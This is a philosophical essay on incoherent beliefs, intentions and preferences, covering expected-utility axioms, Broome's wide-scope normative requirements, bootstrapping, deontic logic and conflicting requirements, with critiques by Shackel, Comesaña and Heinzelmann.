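# Inconsistent Preferences and Intentions: What Rationality Requires, and Whether Agents Can Be Assumed Coherent

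## Beliefs, intentions and preferences that do not fit together

Much of what people call irrational consists of mental states that do not fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a woman who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Her three beliefs cannot all be true. A shopper may intend to buy groceries today and believe that he must get on his bike now to do so, but not intend to get on it. Preferences can also be circular. In an example from Fogal and Risberg's *Coherence and Incoherence* (2025), someone prefers strawberries to apples, apples to cherries, and cherries to strawberries. Philosophers study such clashes to find out what rationality requires of people. The clashes also matter to economists and decision theorists, because their standard models assume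 agents who are free of them.

Beliefs, intentions and preferences are attitudes, which here means mental states that a person can have reasons for or against and that can agree or conflict with one another. Hunger and pain are mental states but not attitudes, because people do not need reasons to be hungry or in pain.

An intention is more than a strong desire. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *Desire and Intention*, place desires at the start of deliberation, where a person weighs them against each other, and the intention at the end, as a settled decision that only has to be carried out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) stresses that an intention involves commitment, which even a predominant desire may lack. This is why conflicting desires are harmless but conflicting intentions are not. Many people want both to go out tonight and to stay in, but someone who intends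 to do both is making a mistake.

A person prefers A to B when they rank A above B by their own standards, and is indifferent when they rank the two equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) accordingly treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. Some economists have instead tried to define preference by choice, so that a person prefers whatever they choose. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the counterexample of Romeo, who takes poison in the tomb when he could have eloped with Juliet. By the economists' definition, Romeo prefers death to eloping, but he chooses death only because he falsely believes that Juliet is dead. Choices are therefore evidence of preferences only when combined with some view of what the chooser believes.

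### Reasons, and two kinds of rationality

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against something, and other reasons can outweigh it. The fun of the zoo is a reason to go there, but a sick child at home may well be a stronger reason to stay. In the sense used here, a person ought to do what all the reasons, weighed together, favour.

Whether an attitude counts as irrational depends on which reasons are considered. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) discuss Bernard Williams's example of someone who believes that a glass of petrol is a gin and tonic. If a barman served the drink on request and it looks and smells like gin, the facts count against drinking it but the evidence favours drinking it, and nobody would call the customer irrational for taking a sip. If the glass is instead in a mechanic's garage and smells plainly of petrol, only the person's stubborn belief favours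 drinking it, and doing so would be irrational. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that when people criticise an attitude as unreasonable, the relevant reasons are those the evidence supplies.

Substantive rationality, as philosophers call it, means having attitudes that one's reasons support. Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together, whether or not there is good reason to have them. Fogal and Worsnip illustrate the difference with two brothers. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but several failed attempts have convinced him that he cannot fly. Tim shares the first two beliefs and concludes that he can fly. Tim's beliefs fit his evidence less well than Tom's, since he holds two wild beliefs about himself and Tom holds one, but Tim's beliefs are consistent and Tom's are not. A single scale of rationality would have to rank one brother above the other,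 and would therefore miss one of these differences.

Judging whether a person's attitudes fit together takes far less information than judging whether the person has good reasons for them. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief is supported by good reasons, but they can agree at once that the two beliefs conflict, and so can someone with no political views.

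Some philosophers do not accept that there are two kinds of rationality. John Broome uses the word "rationality" only for the structural kind, and others try to derive one kind from the other. Philosophers also dispute how much of this disagreement is only about the word, because Broome does not deny that people have reasons or that there are things they ought to do.

### Preference rankings and utility functions

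For preferences, decision theorists have made the idea of fitting together exact. Write A ≽ B for "the agent either prefers A to B or is indifferent between them". A strict preference, A ≻ B, is then A ≽ B without B ≽ A, and indifference is both at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins its account of rational preference with two axioms:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
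- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness rules out preference gaps. A person has a preference gap when they have no ranking of two options, whereas someone who is indifferent ranks them equally. A little reflection would fill some gaps. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing yet to settle which. Still others may be impossible to fill, as when someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Such a person is not obviously irrational, and many philosophers deny that they are, because they think rationality governs the judgments people make but does not require them to make one.

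Transitivity excludes cycles. If the fruit-eater prefers strawberries to apples and apples to cherries, transitivity puts strawberries at least level with cherries, and the preference for cherries over strawberries contradicts that. (Transitivity can also fail without a cycle, when someone prefers A to B and B to C but has no view about A and C.)

An agent who satisfies both axioms over a finite set of options has a utility function, which assigns numbers to the options so that A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when A ≽ B. Hausman pictures an agent, Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Every option has a row because her preferences are complete, and no option needs two because they are transitive, so Jill can number the rows from the bottom up. To prove that a utility function exists, we can score each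 option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's. If the preference is strict, A's count includes A but B's does not, so A's score is higher. By completeness, these cases cover every pair of options.

A utility function cannot represent a preference cycle, because it would need u(strawberries) > u(apples) > u(cherries) > u(strawberries), and no number is greater than itself. It also cannot represent a gap, where someone neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Someone with cyclic preferences may also lose money if a trader can charge them for each step around the cycle, but the utility function would be impossible even without traders.

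These utility numbers show only the order in which a person ranks the options. If someone ranks three fruits, with strawberries first and cherries last, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking just as well as 100, 7 and 0. Hausman warns against reading utility as a quantity of pleasure, or as something people pursue in addition to the fruit.

### Adding risk

Rank is too little to go on once outcomes are uncertain. Compare an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers show only rank, the 5 could as well be a 10, and then the second gamble averages 5 and looks better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944 by considering preferences over lotteries, that is, over options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They added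 two axioms to completeness and transitivity:

- Continuity: if C ≽ B ≽ A, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields C with probability p and A otherwise.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when the agent finds "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability: EU = Σ pₖu(Oₖ).

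To see how the axioms do this, suppose a holiday-maker likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Let u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. By continuity, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. Now suppose the holiday-maker is offered an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Independence allows Bangkok to be replaced with the equally good gamble, which leaves a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is also 3/8. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a chance of the best outcome against the worst, and the agent prefers the greater chance of the best. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would score 4, but it would still lie three quarters of the way up, so the utilities now represent the relative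 distances between options as well as their order.

In the debate about artificial agents, "coherent" usually means having preferences that an expected utility function can represent in this way. The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything, and it places almost no limit on what the agent can want. Hausman's Peter prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots, and that preference alone violates no axiom.

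Both of the added axioms have critics. Continuity implies that a small enough probability of dying would be worth accepting for ten dollars. Many people feel that no such probability would be, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. The French economist Maurice Allais posed a harder case for independence. In his first choice, people can have $2,400 for certain or a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. In the second, they can have 34 chances in 100 of $2,400 or 33 chances in 100 of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The second choice is the first with 66 chances of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same ranking in each, and no utility function yields both preferences. People who have these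 preferences often see nothing to correct, even though independence seems compelling when stated in the abstract.

### Not clashing is less than fitting together

In most of the philosophical literature, attitudes count as coherent as long as they do not conflict. Fogal and Risberg think this standard is too lenient, and they sort combinations of attitudes into three kinds.

| | Support one another | Clash | Unrelated |
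|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It is raining; if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet | It is raining; if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are not wet | It is raining; a dropped egg will break; Washington D.C. is the US capital |
| Preferences | Strawberries over apples; apples over cherries; strawberries over cherries | Strawberries over apples; apples over cherries; cherries over strawberries | Strawberries over apples; *Star Wars* over *Star Trek*; talking with people over talking with parrots |
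| Intentions, with a belief | Intending to run; believing that this takes getting out of bed; intending to get up | Intending to run; believing that this takes getting out of bed; intending not to get up | Intending to run; believing that dinner requires buying pasta; intending to phone one's mother |

The unrelated attitudes in the last column do not conflict, but they also do not support one another as those in the first column do. Fogal and Risberg compare this to pleasure and pain, since a life without pain is not necessarily pleasant. Attitudes can also support one another without there being good reasons for them. A man who intends to hurt himself, believes that he can do so only by hurting someone else, and intends to hurt someone else has attitudes that support one another, but he may have no good reason for any of them.

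Fogal and Risberg conclude that structural rationality cannot consist only of prohibitions, since a list of forbidden combinations permits those in both the first and last columns. Alex Worsnip has suggested to them that there may be a weak and a strong notion of coherence, with the prohibitions capturing the weak one. They reply that opposites such as tall and short normally call for matching explanations, so a theory that cannot explain why attitudes support each other probably cannot explain why they clash either. The classification is persuasive, but the argument against prohibition-only theories is less secure, because a rule against cyclic preferences could be correct without explaining why other preferences belong together.

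Philosophers commonly write such prohibitions as conditionals. The shopper's would be: if he intends to shop and believes that he must get on his bike to do so, then he intends to get on his bike. Here "if" is the logician's material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part false:

"if p, then q" is equivalent to "not p, or q".

The shopper can therefore make his conditional true by intending to get on the bike, giving up the shopping, or ceasing to believe that shopping requires a bike. Everyday uses of "if" often convey more than this material reading, and Dreier argues in *Practical Conditionals* that it is a mistake to base an account of requirements on it. Broome does base his account on it. What he called a normative requirement in *Normative requirements* (1999) applies to the whole conditional, not only to its second part.

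## Broome's distinction between requirements, reasons and obligations

Broome attached the requirement to the whole conditional because he thought philosophers had confused requirements with reasons. A fact can be a reason to do something, but Broome argues that beliefs and intentions do not work in the same way, so intending to open a bottle of wine does not in itself give someone a reason to fetch a corkscrew. In his view, normative requirements, not reasons, govern correct reasoning, whether it ends in a belief or an intention.

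### Four relations

In the 1999 article, Broome distinguishes four relations that can hold between p and q, using "ought" and "reason" as verbs to name two of them. If p oughts q, then p makes it the case that q ought to be so. In an example from Shackel's *Scope or focus?* (2018), Fred's starving oughts you to feed him. If p reasons q, then p is a reason for q, as the fun of the zoo is a reason to go there. If p requires q, the relation is a normative requirement, and "p recommends q" is its weaker counterpart.

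In the table, O stands for "it ought to be the case that", R for "there is a reason for it to be the case that", and the arrow for the material conditional.

| | Detaching | Non-detaching |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | p oughts q: p → Oq | p requires q: O(p → q) |
| Slack | p reasons q: p → Rq | p recommends q: R(p → q) |

A relation between p and q is strict if things cannot be entirely as they ought to be when p holds and q does not. If Fred is starving and you do not feed him, something has gone wrong, so the relation is strict. If the zoo would be fun and you do not go, nothing need have gone wrong, because a child at home may be sick. The fun is a reason to go, and reasons are slack because other reasons can outweigh them.

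A relation between p and q is detaching if the relation and p together imply a conclusion about q alone. For example, "Fred is starving" and "if Fred is starving, you ought to feed him" together imply that you ought to feed him. This inference uses modus ponens, the rule that "p" and "if p, then q" imply "q". Modus ponens does not apply to O(p → q), because that formula is a claim that a conditional ought to be true, not a conditional itself. Philosophers say that "ought" has narrow scope in p → Oq, where it covers only the second part, and wide scope in O(p → q), where it covers the whole conditional.

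Recommendation is both slack and non-detaching. Suppose a woman intends to get fit and believes that swimming is one of several good ways to do so. Her intention recommends that she intend to swim. The recommendation is slack because she could take up running instead without fault. It is non-detaching because she may have no reason to swim, despite her intention, if she has a heart condition that makes all exercise dangerous.

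### Why the formula is not a definition

If p requires q, then it ought to be the case that if p, then q, written O(p → q). The converse does not hold. In Broome's example, someone ought to clean their teeth. "They clean their teeth" is logically equivalent to "if it is either raining or not raining, they clean their teeth", because it is always either raining or not raining. If equivalent statements can replace each other after "ought", then it ought to be the case that, if it is either raining or not raining, they clean their teeth. This has the form O(p → q), but the fact that it is either raining or not raining does not require them to clean their teeth.

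Comesaña points out a similar difficulty with things that ought not to be so in *Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*. Suppose that you ought not to believe that the earth is flat. If whatever follows from what ought to be also ought to be, then it ought to be that either you do not believe that the earth is flat or you believe that pigs can fly. This is equivalent, by the definition of the material conditional, to O(you believe the earth is flat → you believe pigs can fly). Yet nobody would say that the first belief requires the second. The detaching formulas have the same weakness. If Fred is well fed, "Fred is starving → you ought to paint him blue" is true because its first part is false.

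Broome therefore describes a normative requirement as the conditional "with determination added, from left to right", meaning that p has to be what calls for q. Comesaña fairly objects that Broome explains little about what determination is. But Broome's main argument needs only the claims that "p requires q" implies O(p → q) and that it does not imply p → Oq.

### Three cases

Broome applies these distinctions to people who believe they ought to do something. Suppose Ann believes she ought to take a break from work but does not intend to take one. By the strictness test, she cannot be entirely as she ought to be, because she does not intend to do something she believes she ought to do. (The test assumes that this clash is itself a fault, which Broome later came to doubt.) So Ann's belief is not merely a reason to take a break. Way makes the same point about such clashes in general in *The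 Normativity of Rationality*. People often do nothing wrong when they fail to do what they have some reason to do, so a mere reason cannot explain why something is always wrong with a person in Ann's state.

The relation is strict, but it does not detach. If it did, believing that you ought to do something would make it true that you ought to do it, so someone who believed that he ought to murder his aunt would be right. Philosophers call this fallacy bootstrapping, because the person's attitude would create a reason or an obligation out of nothing. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) says he learned from Michael Bratman that bootstrapping is impossible. Ann's belief requires her, in Broome's sense, to intend to take a break, but it does not follow that she ought to.

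Believing what follows from one's beliefs works in the same way. Comesaña's example is a man who has not yet opened his eyes and believes that it is raining only because he is a gloomy person. Rain is a kind of precipitation, so he would not be as he ought to be if he believed that it was raining but not that there was precipitation. But if the relation detached, his groundless belief would oblige him to hold a second one. Worse, every proposition follows from itself, so he would be obliged to believe that it is raining just because he already believes it, and every belief would justify itself in the same way.

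A person's beliefs have endless trivial consequences, and nobody is at fault for not believing them all. Broome later allowed for this by limiting the requirement to consequences that matter to you. In this version, rationality requires you to satisfy the whole of this conditional: if you believe p, believe that if p then q, and it matters to you whether q, then you believe q.

The example of the wine and the corkscrew illustrates reasoning about means. A host intends to open the wine and believes she must fetch the corkscrew to do so. If she does not intend to fetch it, she is not entirely as she ought to be, so this relation too is strict. But if she ought not to open the wine, because she is about to drive her guests home, her intention does not make it true that she ought to fetch the corkscrew. It may not give her even a weak reason to do so. Shackel (2014), in *A Problem for the Unity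 of Normativity*, gives the example of a man who wants to poison his wealthy aunt and must use cyanide to do it. If "ought" could be detached from "if you want to poison your aunt, you ought to use cyanide", it would follow that he ought to give her cyanide.

Broome has since revised his account of means in two ways. A simple requirement to intend whatever you believe is necessary for your end is too demanding, because some necessary things will come about without anyone's intending them. Suppose that the Queen intends to catch a ten o'clock plane and must be awake at six to do so. She means to get up at five anyway to feed the corgis. She can be perfectly rational without forming any intention to be awake at six. Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, accordingly states a more careful requirement, which comes to the following, where e is the end and m the means. Rationality requires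 of you that, if

1. you intend e,
2. you believe that without m, e would fail for that reason, and
3. you believe that without your own present intention to bring m about, m would fail for that reason,

then you intend m.

Broome also revised his explanation of why the host's reasoning is correct. He once thought that modus ponens explained it, since the contents of her attitudes can look like an instance of that rule: I shall open the wine; if I open the wine, I shall fetch the corkscrew; so I shall fetch the corkscrew. In his *Replies* to critics, Broome (2015) calls this "a bad mistake". Someone may intend to visit Venice and believe that, if she does, people selling handbags will pester her. She can correctly come to believe that they will pester her, but it would be absurd for her to come to intend that they do. The example refutes Broome's earlier explanation of correct practical reasoning.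 It does not count against the requirement to intend the means, because being pestered is not a means of visiting Venice.

### How blocking detachment prevents bootstrapping

On the wide-scope reading, the would-be poisoner ought to satisfy the conditional "if he wants to poison his aunt, he gives her cyanide". He can satisfy it by giving up the wish. Broome compares inferring that he ought to give her cyanide to a familiar fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. Tom is a bachelor, but it does not follow that he is necessarily unmarried, because he could have married.

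Some conclusions do follow from O(p → q), given the standard logic of "ought". O(p → q) and Op yield Oq. If the host ought to have both her intention to open the wine and her belief about the corkscrew, then she ought to intend to fetch the corkscrew. Similarly, O(p → q) and O(not q) yield O(not p). If the gloomy man ought not to believe that there is precipitation, then he ought not to believe that it is raining. A requirement can thus extend an existing obligation from one attitude to another, but it cannot create an obligation where there was none. Because requirements do not detach, a person can be under two conflicting requirements without it being true that she both ought and ought not to do the same thing.

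Joseph Raz tried another route to the unwanted conclusion that there is a reason to take the means. If there is a reason to satisfy the conditional about means, then there is a reason either to give up the end or to take the means. Since either would do, Raz argued, there is a reason for each. Broome answers with a case in which you have a decisive reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could eat the good lunch on the table, or you could kill yourself. You have a reason to do one or the other, since either would prevent hunger, but you have no reason to kill yourself. The counterexample shows that a reason to do one of two things need not be a reason to do each.

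Kieran Setiya's objection, which Way reports, is harder to dismiss. It relies on the principle that if you ought to do something and there is only one way to do it, you ought to do it that way. A smoker might intend to smoke, believe that he must buy cigarettes to do so, and be psychologically incapable of dropping either attitude. He can then avoid incoherence only by intending to buy cigarettes, so if he ought to avoid it, he ought to intend to buy them. Some defenders of wide scope deny that an intention can be beyond a person's power to change, and others restrict the principle or the requirement. Each reply is open to doubt, since addicts do seem to have such intentions and the principle is plausible. Still, the objection applies only to people who cannot change their minds, and most smokers and hosts can.

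### Korsgaard's mistake, and Broome's own

Broome thinks that confusing requirements with reasons misled Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian moral philosopher. In a 1997 essay on instrumental reason, she argued that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless something makes the ends themselves worth pursuing. This would follow if the requirement were a reason to take the means, since intending to open the wine could hardly give the host a reason to fetch the corkscrew if she had no reason to open it. But on Broome's account the host is under a normative requirement whether or not her end is good, because she could comply by abandoning it. His account does not explain where the requirement gets its force, which Korsgaard also wanted to know.

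Broome finds the same confusion in his own earlier work. G. E. Moore held that nobody can know for certain what they ought to do, because this depends on consequences that nobody can fully foresee. Broome had replied that practical reasoning can tell people what they ought to do even when they are uncertain, but he retracts this in the 1999 article. Suppose your beliefs about the risks of a sailing trip, together with the value you place on it, require you to go. It does not follow that you ought to go, because you may be wrong about the risks, so even faultless reasoning may not tell you what you ought to do.

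People sometimes say in such a case that you ought subjectively to go sailing, whatever you ought objectively to do. Broome calls the term "ought subjectively" unsatisfactory. He thinks there is only one "ought", which takes everything into account. In his view, your attitudes require you to go sailing, but that doesn't make it true that you ought to.

### Shackel's objection

Shackel thinks the sailing case exposes a flaw in the theory. Broome maintains that practical reasoning requires you to go sailing, even though it may not be true that you ought to. "Requires" could be relational here, like "is north of", and describe how sailing is connected to your beliefs and values. Or it could be monadic, ascribing a property to sailing by itself, as "is wet" ascribes a property to the deck.

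Shackel argues that Broome needs to read being required both as a monadic property and as a relation. If it is a monadic property, sailing has a normative force of its own. But Broome recognised only one kind of normativity, so sailing would both have that force and lack it. If it is a relation, there is no contradiction, but no requirement attaches to sailing itself, and Shackel concludes that rationality gives you no guidance about whether to sail. He finds the same ambiguity in Broome's remarks about an imaginary tortoise who resists reasoning about means. Broome denies that such reasoning places the tortoise "under any detached necessity", but insists that rationality requires the tortoise to intend the means to his ends.

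Shackel's remedy is to distinguish correctness, the kind of normativity found in the rules of chess and the conventions of handshaking, from directivity, the kind found in ethics, which settles what people ought to do. The would-be poisoner who reaches for the cyanide acts correctly by the standards of instrumental rationality, but it does not follow that he ought to reach for it. Narrow-scope requirements that concern only correctness therefore give the guidance Shackel wants without creating obligations.

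The best reply is that Broome's remarks about the tortoise and the sailing trip may be shorthand, in which case he needs only the relational reading. English speakers routinely attach "requires" to the second part of a conditional when they mean the whole. "If you jump from a plane, your survival requires you to have a parachute" is true, but Broome (2007) observes in *Requirements* that it is false if we take the word order literally. A person who jumps could have stayed on the plane and survived without a parachute. Survival requires the whole conditional, "if you jump, you have a parachute."

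Shackel's remaining complaint, about guidance, assumes that people can be guided only by a requirement on the act itself. Broome's account of reasoning gives reason to doubt this. In one of his examples, someone intends to attend a conference and learns that she must register in advance. She might tell herself that she is going to the conference, that she won't get in without registering first, and so that she will register. She moves from an intention and a belief to a new intention without mentioning any requirement. She does this by following a rule, much as people follow rules of grammar they could not state. If reasoning works this way, it can guide her even if no requirement to register holds by itself.

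Broome's 2015 reply to a later paper of Shackel's adds an argument against detaching narrow-scope requirements of rationality. Suppose that morality makes it the case that you ought to intend acts of kindness, and that you do intend them. Rationality may require of you that, if you have this intention, you act in a certain way. Even so, rationality alone does not require the act, because it was morality that demanded the intention. (Strictly, Broome denies that rationality can require any physical act, since two people with identical minds are equally rational even if an accident stops one of them from acting.)

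Broome has, however, largely come to agree with Shackel about how to divide normativity. By 2007 he was distinguishing a wide sense of "normative", in which every rule that makes something correct or incorrect is normative, from a narrow sense, in which a requirement is normative only if it constitutes a reason. He also apologised for changing the meaning of "normative requirement", which he now reserved for the narrow sense. Shackel (2015) welcomes the change and notes that he and Broome now use "requirement" for correctness and keep "ought" and "reason" for what he calls directivity. They still disagree about scope, and on that question the reply on Broome's behalf is incomplete. It shows how the host can reason her way to fetching the corkscrew, but she would satisfy a wide-scope requirement equally well by giving up on the wine or persuading herself that the bottle had a screw cap.

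## How inconsistent attitudes can require an act and forbid it

The host can comply with a requirement in several ways, which matters most when her plans clash. Suppose she plans to open the wine and also to keep watch on the dining room. She believes that she must fetch the corkscrew from another room to open the wine, and that she must stay in the dining room to watch it. Her first plan requires her to intend to fetch the corkscrew, and her second requires her to intend not to fetch it.

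Beliefs can clash in the same way. Suppose someone believes that platypuses lay eggs and that no mammal lays eggs, but also that platypuses suckle their young and that only mammals do so. The first two beliefs require him to believe that platypuses are not mammals, and the other two require him to believe that they are.

Inconsistent attitudes can also require and forbid the same act. Suppose a man has promised to go to a friend's wedding and concludes on Monday that he ought to go. On Tuesday he wakes with a fever and concludes that he ought not to go, but he keeps his first belief too because he never puts the two together. If believing that you ought to do something requires you to do it, his first belief requires him to go and his second requires him not to. (Strictly, Broome would now say that the beliefs require him to intend to go and to intend not to go.) Cyclic preferences may make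 conflicting demands in a similar way.

### What follows from the clash

Let p be the guest's belief that he ought to go, r his belief that he ought not to go, and q his going. On Broome's 1999 account:

1. O(p → q)
2. O(r → not q)

If each of two things ought to be so, it seems that both ought to be so. This principle, aggregation, gives:

3. O((p → q) and (r → not q))

A second principle, inheritance, holds that whatever follows logically from what ought to be so also ought to be so. A man who had both beliefs and made both conditionals true would have to go and not go. Making both conditionals true therefore entails lacking at least one of the beliefs, so:

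4. O(not both p and r)

The guest ought not to have both beliefs. The derivation does not show which one he should give up or whether he ought to go.

The corkscrew case also needs the premise that she ought not to intend to fetch the corkscrew while also intending not to. These are two different intentions, and a muddled person could have both. If that premise is true, the same two principles show that she ought not to combine her two plans with her beliefs about what they involve. The platypus case likewise needs the premise that people ought not to have contradictory beliefs.

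Suppose that requirements did detach, so that p → Oq and r → O(not q) were both true of the guest. He has both beliefs, so modus ponens yields both Oq and O(not q). Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of "ought", rules this out with axiom D, by which if something ought to be so, it is not the case that its opposite ought to be so. Uzquiano, in *Deontic Logic*, describes the axiom as the presupposition that only what is permissible can be obligatory. Without the axiom, aggregation would make it obligatory for the guest both to go and not to go. Since everything follows from a contradiction, inheritance would then make everything obligatory.

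Some logicians allow conflicting obligations. In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic*, Goble (2003) ranks possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, from better to worse. He gets standard deontic logic by assuming that the ranking is transitive and compares every pair of worlds, and a weaker logic that permits conflicts by dropping such assumptions. Another approach, which van der Torre and Tan (2003) trace to Bas van Fraassen, combines obligations only when a person could fulfil them together. Broome's derivation is valid even under this restricted rule, because the guest could make both conditionals true by dropping one belief and acting on the other. The derivation therefore does not assume that obligations never conflict.

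### Why the guest cannot weigh the two requirements

The fun of the zoo and the needs of a sick child also favour incompatible acts. A parent settles that conflict by weighing the reasons, and facing it need not mean that anything is wrong with the parent. The guest's two requirements are strict, so neither can outweigh the other, and he can escape the conflict only by changing his mind. He may well do so by weighing his promise against the risk of infecting the other guests, but those are reasons for and against going, and the requirements themselves are not among them.

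A requirement can also conflict with the balance of reasons, for example when the host who intends to open the wine is about to drive her guests home. Broome says that the requirement then does not count towards what she ought to do.

Broome also uses inconsistent agents to argue against the "subjective ought". If a person subjectively ought to do whatever his attitudes require, the wedding guest subjectively ought to go and subjectively ought not to. Broome concludes that the subjective ought cannot be a kind of ought, since nobody ought both to do something and not to do it. Normative requirements avoid the contradiction because they do not detach, meaning that a person's attitudes can require an act without it following that he ought to do it.

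A defender could instead say that what someone subjectively ought to do depends on his evidence. The guest's evidence might clearly favour staying at home, whatever he believes. This avoids the contradiction but abandons the original idea that what someone subjectively ought to do is what his own attitudes require. Broome's argument therefore succeeds against that idea but not against the evidence-based version.

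### Obligations that begin with a failure

Comesaña, in *Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, compares normative requirements with a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. The puzzle concerns what people ought to do once they have failed to do something else they ought to do. Comesaña's version has four sentences:

1. You ought to take the trash out.
2. It ought to be that if you take the trash out, you tell your spouse that you will.
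3. If you do not take the trash out, you ought not to tell your spouse that you will.
4. You do not take the trash out.

All four could be true together. But 1 and 2 seem to imply that you ought to tell your spouse, and 3 and 4 seem to imply that you ought not to. Logicians call the first inference deontic detachment, because it starts from what you ought to do, and the second factual detachment, because it starts from what you actually do. Accepting both inferences leads to the same contradiction as the guest's detached requirements.

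Rewriting the sentences with material conditionals does not help. If sentence 3 has wide scope, it means that you ought either to take the trash out or not to tell your spouse. That follows from sentence 1 by inheritance, so sentence 3 would add nothing. If sentence 2 has narrow scope, it follows from sentence 4, because a material conditional with a false first part is true.

Comesaña's solution is to treat conditional obligation as a basic notion, written O(q | p) and read "q ought to be so, given p". O(q | p) is true when q holds in all the best possible worlds where p holds. In the best worlds where you leave the trash, you at least do not mislead your spouse, so sentence 3 is true. But in the best worlds overall, you take out the trash and say that you will, so you still ought to do both. On this account, deontic detachment is valid and factual detachment is not.

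Comesaña proposes reading normative requirements in the same way. The gloomy man believes without evidence that it is raining. If he also believes that there is precipitation, he does better than someone who has only the first belief, but he still ought to have neither.

Broome's result still holds after this change. Suppose O(q | p) and O(not q | r), and suppose p and r were both true in one of the best worlds overall. That world would be among the best worlds where p is true, so q would be true in it, and among the best worlds where r is true, so q would be false in it. That is impossible, so p and r are not both true in any of the best worlds, and the guest ought not to have both beliefs.

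The two accounts differ on how he escapes the conflict when he stops believing that he ought not to go. On Broome's account, he satisfies the second conditional by making its first part false. On Comesaña's, he cancels the second requirement without satisfying it, much as a bet that you will be happy if you win the lottery is called off if you don't win.

### Whether a conflict always shows a fault

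If the guest ought not to have both beliefs, then his conflict is evidence that something is wrong with him. In *Requirements*, Broome uses this idea to argue that nobody ever faces a dilemma, in which they ought to do something and also ought not to do it. Someone with good evidence for two facts can rationally believe both. But nobody can rationally believe that they are in a dilemma, because they would then have to intend both to act and not to act. So nobody could have good evidence of being in a dilemma, which Broome thinks would be extraordinary if dilemmas existed. He admits that the argument is surprising and that others may draw a different conclusion.

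Heinzelmann's *Rationality is not coherence* discusses Agamemnon, the Greek commander, who believes both that he ought to sacrifice his daughter to appease a goddess and that he ought not to. These beliefs are not formally contradictory, because "he ought not to sacrifice her" differs from "it is not the case that he ought to". But he violates either the ban on contradictory intentions or Enkrasia, Broome's requirement to intend what you believe you ought to do and believe is up to you. Heinzelmann argues that Agamemnon may have excellent evidence for both beliefs, and that it would be cruel for a theory of rationality to require him to drop one. She prefers the view that a person is rational when he responds adequately to the reasons available to him, which Agamemnon may do by believing that he is trapped.

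Heinzelmann's objection is strong only if an all-things-considered ought can arise in some way other than by one set of reasons outweighing another. She stipulates that both of Agamemnon's beliefs concern what he ought to do all things considered. If that depends on which reasons are weightier, he thinks that the reasons for the sacrifice outweigh the reasons against it, and also that the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it. It is hard to see how evidence could support both beliefs. He could instead believe that he has two terrible and incompatible moral duties, without thinking that each outweighs the other, but then Enkrasia would make no conflicting demands on him.

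Broome might also say that Enkrasia does not apply to people who believe they are in a dilemma. Heinzelmann replies with the example of a woman who believes that she ought to volunteer for Doctors Without Borders, and also that she ought not to, because she ought to volunteer for Amnesty International. If she keeps postponing the decision and helps at a dubious local charity that offers free cake, she seems irrational because she is not doing what she believes she ought to do, yet the exemption would excuse her.

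In Heinzelmann's second case, which involves no belief in a dilemma, a dieter has to choose at lunchtime between two and three courses for her boss's banquet that evening. She believes she ought to skip dessert but gives in to temptation and orders it. She also believes she ought not to reconsider, since changing the order would be rude and a waste of time. Another of Broome's requirements, Persistence of Intention, now applies: if you intend something and no mental event cancels the intention, then later you either still intend it or are considering whether to do it.

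During the afternoon, Enkrasia requires the dieter to intend to skip dessert and to intend not to reconsider. Persistence requires her either to reconsider or to keep intending to have dessert. She cannot satisfy Persistence by not having formed that intention, because she has already formed it. Broome accepts that a requirement detaches when its condition is necessarily true, and he counts past events as necessary.

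This conflict arises from a fault, because the dieter violated Enkrasia when she ordered. She can still escape it by giving up one of her beliefs, though Heinzelmann notes that her evidence might support both, for example if the menu lists the calories and her boss is watching to see whether she eats. A natural remedy is to limit Persistence to intentions formed rationally. Heinzelmann rejects this because of an example from Michael Bratman, in which someone irrationally sets out for one of two concerts, reconsiders on the way, and rationally continues because that concert is now closer. But the example shows only that a person may keep to a plan with irrational origins, which the limited requirement does not forbid. The remedy therefore seems to be a good answer to the dieter's case.

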